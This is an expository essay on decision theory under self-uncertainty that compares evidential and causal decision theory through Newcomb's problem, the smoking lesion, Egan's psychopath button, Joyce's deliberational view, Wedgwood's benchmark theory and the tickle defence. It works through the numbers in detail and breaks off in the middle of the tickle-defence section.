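# Decision theory for agents who only partly know their own dispositions

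## When a choice is evidence about the chooser

Decision theory studies how an agent, whether a person or a computer program, should choose when it cannot be sure what its acts will lead to. The standard advice is to list the possible outcomes of each act, weight the value of each outcome by its probability, and take the act with the highest total. For most choices nobody disputes which probabilities to use, but disputes arise when the act is itself evidence about the agent. A man who finds himself betting the rent money learns something about his character, and if men with that character also tend to drink, he has evidence that he may do so too. Philosophers have disagreed since about 1970 over whether he should count this evidence while he is still deciding whether to bet.

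A disposition is a tendency to choose in certain ways, whether or not the agent knows of it. A hidden trait is a feature, such as a gene or a motive, that influences an agent's choices but that the agent cannot observe directly. A gambler, for example, may have to infer his own traits from his choices, much as a stranger would.

An agent's credence in a claim is its degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. Its conditional probability for S given A, written P(S | A), is its credence in S on the supposition that A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual definition, which is P(S and A) divided by P(A) when P(A) is not zero. If P(S | A) is higher than P(S), A is evidence for S, even if A does not cause S. In the encyclopedia's example, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads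 too, although the first toss has no effect on the second.

The coin's bias links the tosses because it influences both. A factor that produces two effects, when neither effect produces the other, is their common cause. Suppose somebody measures the bias and finds that the coin lands heads seven times in ten. The chance of heads on the second toss is then 0.7, whatever happened on the first. The measured bias screens off one toss from the other, meaning that the first result gives no further evidence about the second to anyone who knows the bias. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, use the term "conjunctive fork" for a common cause that screens off its effects from each other. Similarly, a fact screens off an act from a trait when, once the agent knows the fact, the act gives no further evidence about the trait.

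### Fisher's gene

The example that decision theorists use most, about smoking and lung cancer, began as a serious medical hypothesis. By the mid-1950s large surveys had found far more lung cancer among cigarette smokers than among non-smokers. In one study of American life insurance policyholders, regular smokers died of it at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher thought doctors were too quick to conclude that smoking caused the cancer. Fisher (1957) offered two other explanations in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, a pair of letters to the *British Medical Journal*. A chronic inflammation that precedes cancer might induce people to smoke, or smoking and cancer might both be "influenced by a common cause, in this case the individual genotype".

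People who had chosen to quit smoking had cancer rates similar to those of non-smokers or light smokers, which looks like strong evidence that smoke causes the cancer. Fisher replied that any theory able to explain the original association could be expected to explain this fact too. His reply makes sense on the genetic hypothesis, because people who manage to quit may never have had the bad gene. Quitting would then indicate good health without causing it.

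The next year, in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, Fisher (1958) compared the smoking habits of identical and fraternal male twins in Germany. Of the 51 identical pairs, 33 were wholly alike, six nearly alike and 12 (about 24 percent) distinctly different. Of the 31 fraternal pairs, 16 (about 52 percent) were distinctly different. This is some evidence that genes influence who smokes, but the twin records contained no cancer cases, so they couldn't show whether genes also influence who gets cancer. Fisher simply expected that groups with different genotypes would differ in cancer rates as well.

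Fisher was wrong about the disease, since smoking does cause lung cancer. In a 1991 article in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, quoted in *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022), P. D. Stolley objected that Fisher never organized a study to follow up his hypothesis, and noted that Fisher was himself a smoker. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, tobacco companies nevertheless promoted the genetic explanation because they assumed that people who believed it would go on smoking.

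Decision theorists disagree about whether such people *should* go on smoking. Imagine a smoker whom the tobacco industry has completely convinced that cigarettes do no harm and that smokers are more likely than others to have a gene that will kill them.

### Two ways to score an act

Everyone agrees that the student in this example should study for her exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, that either way she would have more fun if she did not study, and that she therefore should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whether or not she studies. In the textbook chapter's version, she has a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.2 chance if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8 if she studies, while passing is worth 5 and failing −2 if she does not. The expected value of studying is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and the expected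 value of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

That calculation used probabilities conditional on the act. Evidential decision theory (EDT), whose classic statement is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), makes this the general rule:

EDT score of A = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

Here U is utility, a number measuring how much the agent values an outcome, and Σ is the sum over all possible states S. An agent who follows EDT chooses the act that would be the best news.

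Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. It has several formulations, which agree in ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the one that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981:

CDT score of A = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

Each K is a full hypothesis about whether and how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. The student has credence 0.2 in "I will pass either way", 0.7 in "I will pass only if I study", and 0.1 in "I will fail either way". The calculation again gives 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. The theories agree here because studying is evidence of passing only insofar as it helps bring passing about.

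The formulas differ only in their probability term. EDT uses P(S | A), so an act can change the probability of a state by being evidence for it. CDT uses the unconditional P(K), so the act matters only through the dependence that K describes.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case in which the two scores differ most sharply. Robert Nozick published it in a 1969 essay that, according to Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), introduced the puzzle to philosophers. A transparent box holds £1,000, and an opaque box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The night before, a predictor with an excellent record studied the agent. If she expected one-boxing, she put the million in the opaque box, and if she expected two-boxing, she left it empty. She has no further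 influence on events.

Suppose the agent is 95 percent confident that the prediction is right, and values money in proportion to its amount. Under EDT, one-boxing scores 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and two-boxing scores 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so an agent who follows EDT takes one box. CDT treats the prediction as a fact that the agent can no longer influence. If p is the agent's credence that the million is there, one-boxing scores 1,000,000 × p and two-boxing scores 1,000 more, whatever the value of p. Two-boxing therefore dominates, which means it is better in every state.

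The argument for taking one box is that people who did so nearly always left with £1 million, while people who took both nearly always left with £1,000, and the agent can choose which group to join. Two-boxers reply that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but nobody gets rich by buying the more expensive ticket. On this view, the rich one-boxers got their money because it was already in the box when they chose, and each would have had £1,000 more by taking both.

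Two-boxers also ask the agent to imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. Whether it is full or empty, the friend will want the agent to take both boxes. The agent therefore knows what a fully informed adviser would recommend, yet EDT recommends taking only the opaque box. A related oddity is that EDT can recommend paying to avoid information. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the box unless the agent pays £100,000. The textbook chapter notes that an agent who follows EDT should pay. Once she has seen inside, her choice can give her no more evidence about the contents, so she will take both boxes whatever she sees. The predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. Paying and then one-boxing has an expected value of £850,000, against about £51,000 for refusing to pay.

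This is a real problem for EDT, although one-boxers can point out that people who pay do end up richer. Causal theorists make a concession too. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, but irrational to one-box when the time comes. Philosophers remain split. In a 2020 survey reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 percent favoured two boxes and 31.2 percent favoured one.

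### The smoking lesion

Predictors of that quality are science fiction, but a Newcomb problem can arise without one. In a medical Newcomb problem, a hidden cause, such as a gene or an illness, produces both a tendency to act in a certain way and a bad outcome that the act does not cause. Fisher's gene is an example, and it makes it harder to justify putting off Newcomb problems until such a predictor exists.

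One of the earliest of these cases appears in Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), written in May 1972. A man is deciding whether to smoke and thinks that a genetic disposition may explain the link between smoking and cancer. Stalnaker points out that the probability of an outcome given an act, P(S | A), can differ from P(S) even if the man doesn't believe that the act affects the outcome, and that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to act. If the man avoided smoking to get better evidence, he would be changing the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same. Most later writers discuss a version that replaces the gene with a lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) to work by the philosopher Brian Skyrms from 1980. The dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) uses the name "Fisher's smoking gene problem", and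 the philosopher Reuben Stern calls his restatement "Big Tobacco's Dream".

Yudkowsky and Soares match the stakes to Newcomb's problem by valuing smoking at 1,000 and escaping cancer at 1,000,000. People with the lesion love smoking, and 99 percent of them develop cancer, compared with 1 percent of people without it. The description leaves out how common the lesion is and how strongly it promotes smoking. Computing an EDT score requires both figures, so the following version supplies them.

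Thirty percent of people have the lesion. It influences smoking through a craving, which 90 percent of people with the lesion have and 20 percent of people without it. Eighty percent of people with the craving smoke, compared with 10 percent of those without it. Whether or not they smoke, 80 percent of people with the lesion get cancer, as do 5 percent of people without it. Smoking adds 5 to everyone's utility, with or without the craving, and cancer subtracts 100.

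The chance that someone with the lesion smokes is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. For someone without the lesion it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. A population of 1,000 then divides as follows.

| | Smoke | Refrain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 219 | 81 | 300 |
| No lesion | 168 | 532 | 700 |
| Total | 387 | 613 | 1,000 |

Of the 387 smokers, 219 have the lesion, so P(lesion | smoke) = 219/387 = 0.566. Of the 613 who refrain, 81 have it, so P(lesion | refrain) = 81/613 = 0.132. Before choosing, an agent who treats herself as a typical member of this population assigns a probability of 0.3 to having the lesion, so smoking would be bad news for her and refraining would be good news.

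For the EDT scores she needs the chance of cancer given each act:

P(cancer | smoke) = 0.566 × 0.8 + 0.434 × 0.05 = 0.474

P(cancer | refrain) = 0.132 × 0.8 + 0.868 × 0.05 = 0.149

Smoking scores 5 − 100 × 0.474 = −42.4. Refraining scores −100 × 0.149 = −14.9, so an agent who follows EDT refrains.

To calculate the CDT scores, she keeps her credence in the lesion at 0.3, because nothing she does now can give her a lesion or remove one. The chance of cancer is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275 whether or not she smokes. Smoking scores 5 − 27.5 = −22.5 and refraining scores −27.5, so an agent who follows CDT smokes.

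The gap of 5 between the CDT scores is the value of smoking, and it would be the same at any credence in the lesion. If the agent has the lesion, smoking gives her −75 and refraining −80; if she does not, smoking gives her 0 and refraining −5. The EDT ranking, by contrast, depends on the gap of 0.325 between the two conditional chances of cancer. With that gap, EDT favors refraining whenever the disutility of cancer exceeds about 15.4. If the two chances were equal, EDT would favor smoking however bad cancer was.

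If all 613 people who refrain took up smoking tomorrow, the number of cancers would stay at 275, and each of the 613 would be better off by 5. Those who refrain do fare better on average in the table, at −14.9 against −42.4, and someone might defend refraining on that basis, as one-boxers defend one-boxing. But this argument persuades far fewer people here than in Newcomb's problem. Almost everyone agrees that refraining is the wrong advice, according to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Yudkowsky and Soares think the two problems differ, and defend a third theory, functional decision theory, which recommends both taking one box and smoking.

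None of this is advice to smoke, even for a causal decision theorist who finds Fisher half convincing. Stalnaker's man gave equal credence to the genetic explanation and the ordinary one. Suppose that the ordinary explanation, if true, accounts for the whole gap of 0.325. Smoking would then bring an expected loss of 32.5 if that explanation is true, so a credence of about 0.16 in it is enough for the risk to outweigh the pleasure of 5. Causal decision theory therefore disagrees with EDT only when the agent is nearly certain that smoking is harmless, which is one reason the example feels strange. The entry *Smoking Lesion* on the Alignment Forum criticizes the example for needlessly inverting what everyone knows about cigarettes.

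A credence of 0.566 is right for an observer who has read the table and then learns that a stranger smokes. But the agent may already know, before she chooses, whether she has the craving. In this example the lesion influences smoking only through the craving, so an agent who knew whether she had it would learn nothing more about the lesion from her choice. This reply is called the tickle defence, and if it works, an agent who follows EDT smokes after all.

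EDT's verdict depends on what the agent can know about herself before she acts, a detail that the stories tend to pass over. CDT ranks smoking first regardless. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the agent cannot observe the lesion, which leaves open whether she can notice that she loves smoking. Stalnaker made the stronger stipulation that if the genetic hypothesis is true, the man has no independent way to find out whether he has the nervous disposition that inclines people to smoke. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* goes further and finds no good reason to think that a rational agent must have full information about her own desires. An agent can choose in line with her desires without being able to report them.

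## Causal decision theory and choices that reveal a hidden trait

A smoker who follows CDT does not need to know anything about her cravings, because smoking leaves her better off by 5 with or without the lesion. This dominance argument is the simplest case for CDT, but dominance arguments are easy to misuse, as the student did when she talked herself out of studying for her exam. Causal theorists need to explain why her argument fails and the smoker's works.

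In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) isolates the mistake with two bets on a baseball game. Harry is 90 percent sure that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees pays $1 if they win and costs $2 if they lose, while a bet on the Red Sox pays $2 if they win and costs $1 if they lose. Harry must take one of the bets. If he sorts the possibilities by which team wins, the Yankees bet is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 and the Red Sox bet is worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −$0.70. If he sorts them into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet is better by a dollar in both cases, but taking it will lose him an average of 70 cents a game. The second argument fails because Harry's choice of bet affects whether he wins the bet. It does not affect which team wins, just as smoking does not affect whether someone has the lesion.

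### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis's version of CDT rules out Harry's second way of sorting the possibilities. In the formula Σ P(K) × U(A and K), each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* quotes his requirement that a dependency hypothesis be "maximally specific", which means it must fully specify how the things the agent values depend on her acts. A smoker who cares only about smoking and cancer has four to consider: she will get cancer whatever she does, she will avoid it whatever she does, she will get it only if she smokes, or she will get it only if she refrains. If she is certain that Fisher's story is true, she gives the last two no credence. With the figures used for the smoking lesion, her credence is 0.275 in cancer either way and 0.725 in no cancer either way, which gives the same scores as before, −22.5 for smoking and −27.5 for refraining.

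EDT can use the same hypotheses with P(K | A) in place of P(K), as Egan (2005) writes it in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*. The smoker's credence that she will get cancer whether or not she smokes is then 0.474 when she scores smoking and 0.149 when she scores refraining. She uses these different credences even though she is certain that her choice will not affect which hypothesis is true. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, considers this the deep flaw in EDT. The agent assesses smoking as if she were sure to smoke and refraining as if she were sure to refrain, and at least one of those assumptions conflicts with what she believes about herself.

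In 1981 Lewis complained that a decision theory without causal notions commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". The smoker who refrains gives up a pleasure worth 5 and only lowers her estimate of an unchanged risk. In a passage that *Egan and Agents* quotes, Lewis compared this to the behaviour of an ostrich, since the agent declines something good although declining it "does not at all tend to prevent the evil". The causal position has a drawback. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, an act's EDT score equals its desirability on Jeffrey's account, so anyone who rejects EDT has to hold that rational agents sometimes pass over the more desirable act.

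The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator expresses the causal idea in terms of a diagram. In the smoking example, arrows run from the lesion to the craving, from the craving to smoking, and from the lesion to cancer. The probability of all four together is a product with one factor for each:

P(lesion) × P(craving | lesion) × P(smoke | craving) × P(cancer | lesion)

Conditioning on smoking keeps every factor, so smoking is evidence of the craving, the craving is evidence of the lesion, and the probability of cancer is 0.474. To find P(cancer | do(smoke)), the agent deletes the arrow into smoking, drops the factor P(smoke | craving), and sets smoking to true. The probability of the lesion stays at 0.3 and that of cancer at 0.275, as they would if an experimenter had picked people at random and made them smoke. If smoking did cause cancer, there would also be an arrow from smoking to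 cancer, and the operation would keep it. Deleting the arrow into smoking isolates what smoking would cause, but it doesn't accurately describe how the agent came to smoke, because her actual choice comes partly from her craving.

One-boxers still end up richer than two-boxers, but neither EDT nor CDT earns more in every case. Arntzenius describes one in which EDT loses money. Mary bets on a long series of games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, of which the Yankees win 90%. A winning bet pays $1 on the Yankees and $2 on the Red Sox, while a losing bet costs $2 on the Yankees and $1 on the Red Sox. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win it or lose it. Either way, EDT favors the Red Sox, because she would win more or lose less by backing them. If she follows EDT, she backs them every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game. An agent who follows CDT, and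 sorts the possibilities by which team wins, backs the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

Arntzenius also thinks that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. Suppose someone takes one box in Newcomb's problem and will see inside the opaque box before the game-master pays her. She knows that, whatever she sees, she will wish she had taken both. Two-boxers foresee no such regret, so CDT does better than EDT on this test in Newcomb's problem. But CDT does badly on it in the cases that follow.

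### When the act itself would do the harm

In the smoking lesion case, smoking is harmless. Egan's examples also involve a hidden trait, but one that affects what the act will cause. In the Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. She has practised, her gun is reliable, and Alfred is large and slow, so she thinks she would probably hit him. If she shot and missed, he would find out and things would go very badly for her. She also knows of a brain lesion that makes people more likely to attempt murder but spoils their aim, and most people who shoot have it.

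Joyce gives numbers for a version in which Alfred is a despot. Twenty percent of people have the lesion. Of these, 80 percent can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of the people without it, 10 percent shoot, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. So out of 100 people, 16 shoot and miss, and 8 shoot and hit. Under CDT, the 20 percent figure gives shooting an expected value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = +2, which is better than not shooting. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, and the average result for a shooter is −16.7.

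Egan thinks it is irrational for Mary to shoot, but he reports that some people have no clear intuition about her case. Almost everyone has a clear intuition about his other case, the Psychopath Button, in which an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would prefer a world without psychopaths, but she would much rather live alongside them than die, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

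Suppose that a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to her, that dying costs 100, and that refraining is worth 0. Her credence that she is a psychopath is 0.9 given that she presses and 0.01 given that she refrains. If c is her unconditional credence that she is a psychopath, then:

CDT score of pressing = 10 × (1 − c) − 100 × c = 10 − 110c

At first she thinks she is unlikely to press. If her credence in pressing is about 0.045, then c = 0.045 × 0.9 + 0.955 × 0.01 = 0.05, and pressing scores +4.5. Refraining always scores 0, so under CDT she should press. But once she has decided to press and is sure that she will, c rises to 0.9 and pressing scores −89.

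| Credence that she will press | Credence that she is a psychopath | CDT score of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | +8.9 |
| 0.045 | 0.05 | +4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | −40.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −89 |

Deciding to refrain does not help her either, because an agent who is sure that she will refrain scores pressing at +8.9. Whichever act she settles on, the other then looks better. Joyce classes Egan's cases with Death in Damascus, an older puzzle of this kind. EDT, by contrast, scores pressing at −89 and refraining at 0 from the start, so it recommends refraining, which is what most people think she should do.

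Egan blames the same feature of CDT that lets it handle the smoking lesion well. CDT holds the agent's credences in the dependency hypotheses fixed while she compares her acts, so it ignores what each act would indicate about them. This is harmless when the hidden trait changes the outcomes of both acts by the same amount, but in the button case the trait determines whether pressing kills her. Gallow, in *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, separates two kinds of news that an act can bring: that the world is good, and that the act is in a position to make the world better. One-boxing brings only the first kind, which Gallow agrees is no reason to act. Pressing brings bad news of the second kind. *Egan and Agents* applies Lewis's ostrich comparison to Lewis's own theory here, since an agent who disregards this news is ignoring evidence that her act will kill her.

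Egan also imagines a reliable oracle telling someone that a rabid dog will bite him. The person should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. Poisoning the neighbours' dogs would be a mistake, however good the plan looked beforehand, because he already has excellent evidence that it will fail. Egan concludes that both causal and evidential decision theory are wrong, and says he wishes he had another theory to offer.

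### Letting the credences settle

Joyce replies that Egan stops the calculation too early. He compares the agent to a Blackjack player who has not yet looked at her face-down card. She could calculate that she has a 0.4 chance of holding at least 17 and ask for another card on that basis, but this would be daft when she can just look at the card. The agent at the button also has more evidence readily available. Having found that pressing scores +4.5, she now leans towards pressing. Since psychopaths are the people who press, her leaning is evidence about what the button would do to her. Joyce's principle of Full Information requires her to take such evidence into account before she acts on any score.

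Unlike in EDT, the agent uses a single credence in being a psychopath to score both acts, and she updates this credence as she learns about her own inclinations. Joyce thinks causal theorists overlooked this updating because they developed their theory for Newcomb problems, where it makes no difference. It would also make no difference in the Murder Lesion if a miss were worth +1, because shooting would then score 10 − 9 × P(lesion), which is above 0 whatever Mary's credence.

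Joyce and Arntzenius both borrow a model of deliberation from Skyrms. The agent scores her acts, becomes somewhat more confident that she will do whichever scores better, adjusts her credence in the hidden trait to match, and then scores the acts again. Under one of Joyce's example rules, the agent multiplies her credence in each act by its score and divides by the average score, on a scale where the worst outcome is worth 0. In the button case, she adds 100 to every value, so pressing scores 104.5 and refraining scores 100. If she keeps her two conditional credences fixed, her credence in pressing rises from 0.045 to 0.047, her credence that she is a psychopath rises from 0.05 to 0.052, and the score of pressing on the original scale falls from +4.5 to +4.3.

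She repeats these steps until nothing changes. That happens when her credence c in being a psychopath is 1/11, since 10 − 110c is then 0 and pressing and refraining tie at 0. With these numbers, her credence that she will press also happens to be 1/11. If she had started strongly inclined to press, the negative score would have lowered both credences to the same values. This procedure is deliberational CDT, and Arntzenius and Joyce disagree about what the agent should do when she reaches the tie.

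Arntzenius identifies the decision with the agent's final credences about what she will do. A rational agent ends up 1/11 confident that she will press and 10/11 confident that she will refrain. He uses decision theory to evaluate those credences but not the acts themselves, so the agent gets no advice about whether to press. He admits that this view is "odd, to say the least". He rejects the alternative of letting a chance device press the button with probability 1/11, because people rarely have such a device and an agent who had one would face a different decision. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these cases Arntzenius's proposal also relies on a mistaken way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively defends Joyce's version.

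Joyce's agent may press, refrain, or toss a coin of any bias. She knows that she will regret either act, but Joyce thinks foreseen regret matters only as far as it changes her present scores. Pressing has a 1/11 chance of losing her 100, and refraining has a 10/11 chance of losing her a gain of 10. The expected loss is about 9.1 either way, so she has no more to fear from one act than from the other. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likewise denies that CDT tells her to press. He thinks she should become undecided about what to do and unsure whether she is a psychopath.

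Many people will find it hard to accept that she may press at all. Joyce doubts their intuitions, because people often stick with the status quo for bad reasons. If Alfred is on his way to murder ten people, so that shooting him would prevent a loss, at least some people are no longer comfortable letting him go. Joyce keeps his view even when nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion, because in that case nearly everyone who holds back misses an excellent opportunity. His position is at least consistent, since a causal theorist who accepted CDT even though one-boxers end up richer can hardly give it up because people who press usually die. *Smokers and psychos* (Ahmed 2010) argues that Egan's cases add nothing to the existing case, if any, against CDT.

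Joyce's reply also requires the agent's inclinations to be evidence about the trait. He imagines a device in Mary's brain that switches into the lesion state with a chance of 0.2 at the moment of choice. Wanting to shoot would then give her no evidence about the lesion, so her credence would stay at 0.2 and, according to CDT, she should shoot. Joyce thinks this is correct because Mary is in the same position as someone whose gun misfires one time in five. He acknowledges that some decision theorists deny that an agent can assign probabilities to her own acts while deliberating. If they are right, the process cannot begin.

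### Wedgwood's benchmark

A one-boxer who finds the million would have had £1,000 more by taking both boxes, whereas a psychopath who presses would have lived by refraining. Most people who press would have done better to refrain. Most people who refrain would also have done better to press, since 99 percent of them are not psychopaths and have passed up a gain of 10. But on average, people who press end up worse off by 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89 than if they had refrained, while people who refrain end up worse off by only 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 than if they had pressed.

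In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood builds a decision theory on comparisons of this kind. When Frodo wishes that the trouble had not come in his lifetime, Gandalf tells him that people can decide only what to do with the time they have. Wedgwood takes this to mean that an agent should care only about how her acts compare within each state of the world, and not about whether she is in a nice state or a nasty one, because she has no control over that.

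For a choice between two acts, the benchmark in a state is the average of the acts' values there. An act's comparative value in that state is its own value minus the benchmark. The agent then weights the comparative values by the probability of each state given the act, as in EDT:

Benchmark score of A = Σ P(S | A) × (value of A in S − benchmark in S)

If the agent at the button is a psychopath, pressing is worth −100 and refraining 0, so the benchmark is −50 and the comparative values are −50 for pressing and +50 for refraining. If she is not, pressing is worth 10 and refraining 0, so the benchmark is 5 and the comparative values are +5 and −5. Pressing therefore scores 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 5 = −44.5, and refraining scores 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × (−5) = −4.45, so she should refrain. The scores are half the size of the average losses, which are 89 for pressing and 8.9 for refraining.

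In other cases, Wedgwood's theory gives the same verdicts as causal decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing has a comparative value of +500 in both states and one-boxing has −500, so the agent takes both boxes whatever the probabilities. In the smoking case, smoking has +2.5 and refraining has −2.5, whether or not the agent has the lesion. When there are only two acts and one is better in every state, the theory always favors that act.

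The theory runs into difficulty when there are more than two options. An agent always has countless dreadful options, such as giving all her money to the politician she most despises. If the average includes these, the benchmark is nearly the same large negative number in every state. Subtracting it leaves the acts ranked much as EDT ranks them, so the news-management problem returns. Wedgwood therefore excludes options that the agent is virtually certain she will never choose, and any option that another one dominates. He offers two ways of setting the benchmark for the rest, and does not settle on either.

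The main objection is that the theory violates a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. On a common reading, this principle forbids choosing A when A, B and C are available but B when only A and B are. Wedgwood himself gives an example in which the agent may take one of three boxes.

| | Contents in first state | Contents in second state | Chance of second state if she takes it |
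|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $900 | 0.9 |
| Box B | $2,000 | $0 | 0.9 |
| Box C | $0 | $1,800 | 0.1 |

When only two boxes are available, A beats B by +305 to −305, B beats C by −710 to −810, and C beats A by +45 to −405. Circular preferences are a standard sign of irrationality. As Arntzenius explains, a merchant could charge such an agent for each swap until she was back where she started, although she might foresee this and refuse the first offer. When all three boxes are available, Wedgwood's simpler proposal drops A, because C is never worse than A and sometimes better. The agent then takes B, because B beats C. If someone removes C, which she was not going to take, she switches to A.

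Wedgwood accepts this result. He argues that nobody can be in both situations at once, and that we should expect a theory that compares the available options with each other to give different answers when the options differ. His reply shows that the agent never contradicts herself within a single choice. It is still odd that losing a box she had rejected should give her a reason to change her mind, particularly when Wedgwood insists that the dreadful options must make no difference. He needs a principled way to distinguish options that deserve serious consideration from those that do not, and has only sketched one.

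The agent at the button thus refrains if she follows EDT or Wedgwood's benchmark theory, and may press or refrain if she follows Joyce's theory. The theories disagree because pressing is still evidence that she is a psychopath when she chooses. Even after deliberation has settled her credence that she is one at 1/11, pressing would raise it to 0.9. If she could instead notice, before choosing, some feeling that screened off pressing from psychopathy, her credence c would be the same whichever act she chose. EDT, CDT and the benchmark theory would then all recommend pressing if c was below 1/11 and refraining if it was above.

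## The tickle defence: knowing one's desires before choosing

According to the tickle defence, agents can usually notice such a feeling, and EDT then recommends the choice that causal theorists think is right. Ellery Eells developed the argument in detail in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982). He agrees with causal theorists that people should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thinks no new theory is needed because EDT already gives that answer. He also thinks a theory without causal notions would have important advantages. One is that EDT gives the same scores however the agent sorts the possibilities, so it needs no dependency hypotheses to keep Harry from making his bad bet on the Red Sox.

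The tickle defence is named after an imaginary sensation. *A general defense of PMCEU* (2016) is a chapter of Eells's book, and PMCEU stands for the principle of maximizing conditional expected utility, his name for EDT. The chapter describes a lesion that makes people eat a lot of cholesterol and also hardens their arteries. A man who knows about the lesion wants some eggs benedict. If the lesion works by producing a tickle in the taste buds, he can tell whether he has the lesion by checking for the tickle. Eating the eggs then gives him no further evidence about his arteries, so EDT recommends eating them.

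Few causes of behaviour produce a sensation, or "tickle", that the agent can notice before choosing. Eells therefore relies on a "metatickle", a full description of the agent's own beliefs and desires, which he thinks a rational agent always has available.

### The argument

Eells assumes that if the smoking lesion makes rational people more likely to smoke, it does so only by giving them beliefs and desires that make smoking the best act for them. Two rational people with the same beliefs and desires are then equally likely to smoke, even if only one has the lesion. An agent who knows her beliefs and desires should compare herself with people who share them, and among those people the smokers have the lesion no more often than the non-smokers.

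Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the derivation in symbols. Let A be smoking, L the lesion, S cancer, and T the metatickle. The first step states that the lesion makes no difference to the act once T is given:

P(A | T & L) = P(A | T & not L) = P(A | T)

If L gives no information about A, then A gives none about L. By Bayes' rule, P(L | T & A) equals P(L | T) multiplied by P(A | T & L) / P(A | T), and that fraction is 1. Therefore:

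P(L | T & A) = P(L | T & not A) = P(L | T)

Smoking does not cause cancer in this example, so it can be evidence of cancer only by being evidence of the lesion. It follows that:

P(S | T & A) = P(S | T)

Finally, the agent is certain of T, so her credences already take it into account and P(S | A) equals P(S). The EDT formula then contains the same probabilities as the CDT formula, so an agent who follows EDT smokes.

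The derivation is valid, but it depends on a long list of assumptions:

1. The trait influences the agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires.
2. The trait does not alter her decision rule, which is how she gets from beliefs and desires to a choice.
3. She knows her beliefs and desires fully and with certainty.
4. She does what she chooses to do, or else any slip between choice and act has nothing to do with the trait.
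5. The act has no link to the bad outcome except through the trait.
6. She believes that all of this is true of her.
7. Knowing all this, she still gives each act some chance of happening.

She has to believe the assumptions because EDT uses her credences. If she wrongly believes that the lesion works through her desires, the derivation still holds for her. The last item is a technical requirement, since P(S | not A) is undefined if she is certain that she will smoke.

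The assumption about the decision rule matters because two smokers with the same craving and the same fear of cancer may choose differently if one follows EDT and the other CDT. If the lesion turned people into causal decision theorists, choosing to smoke would be evidence of the lesion even for someone who knew all her desires. In a passage that Khan quotes, Eells replies that the agent takes the lesion's effect on her rule to be negligible, because she believes that the influence of whatever made her rational, such as her training and genes, "will be overwhelming".

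Eells treated some of his assumptions as idealizations. *A general defense of PMCEU* replaces the previous chapter's assumptions with weaker ones that cover any number of acts and states, and offers two theorems to show that EDT gives the right answer wherever CDT does. In 1982 Eells also assumed that a common cause screens off its effects from each other. Eells and Sober dropped this assumption in 1986 and concluded that the defence depends on the nature of rational deliberation rather than of causes.

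### Knowing about the craving

The smoking example from earlier satisfies the assumptions if the agent can tell whether she has the craving. Dividing the same 1,000 people by craving as well as by lesion gives these figures:

| | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Craving, lesion | 216 | 54 |
| Craving, no lesion | 112 | 28 |
| No craving, lesion | 3 | 27 |
| No craving, no lesion | 56 | 504 |

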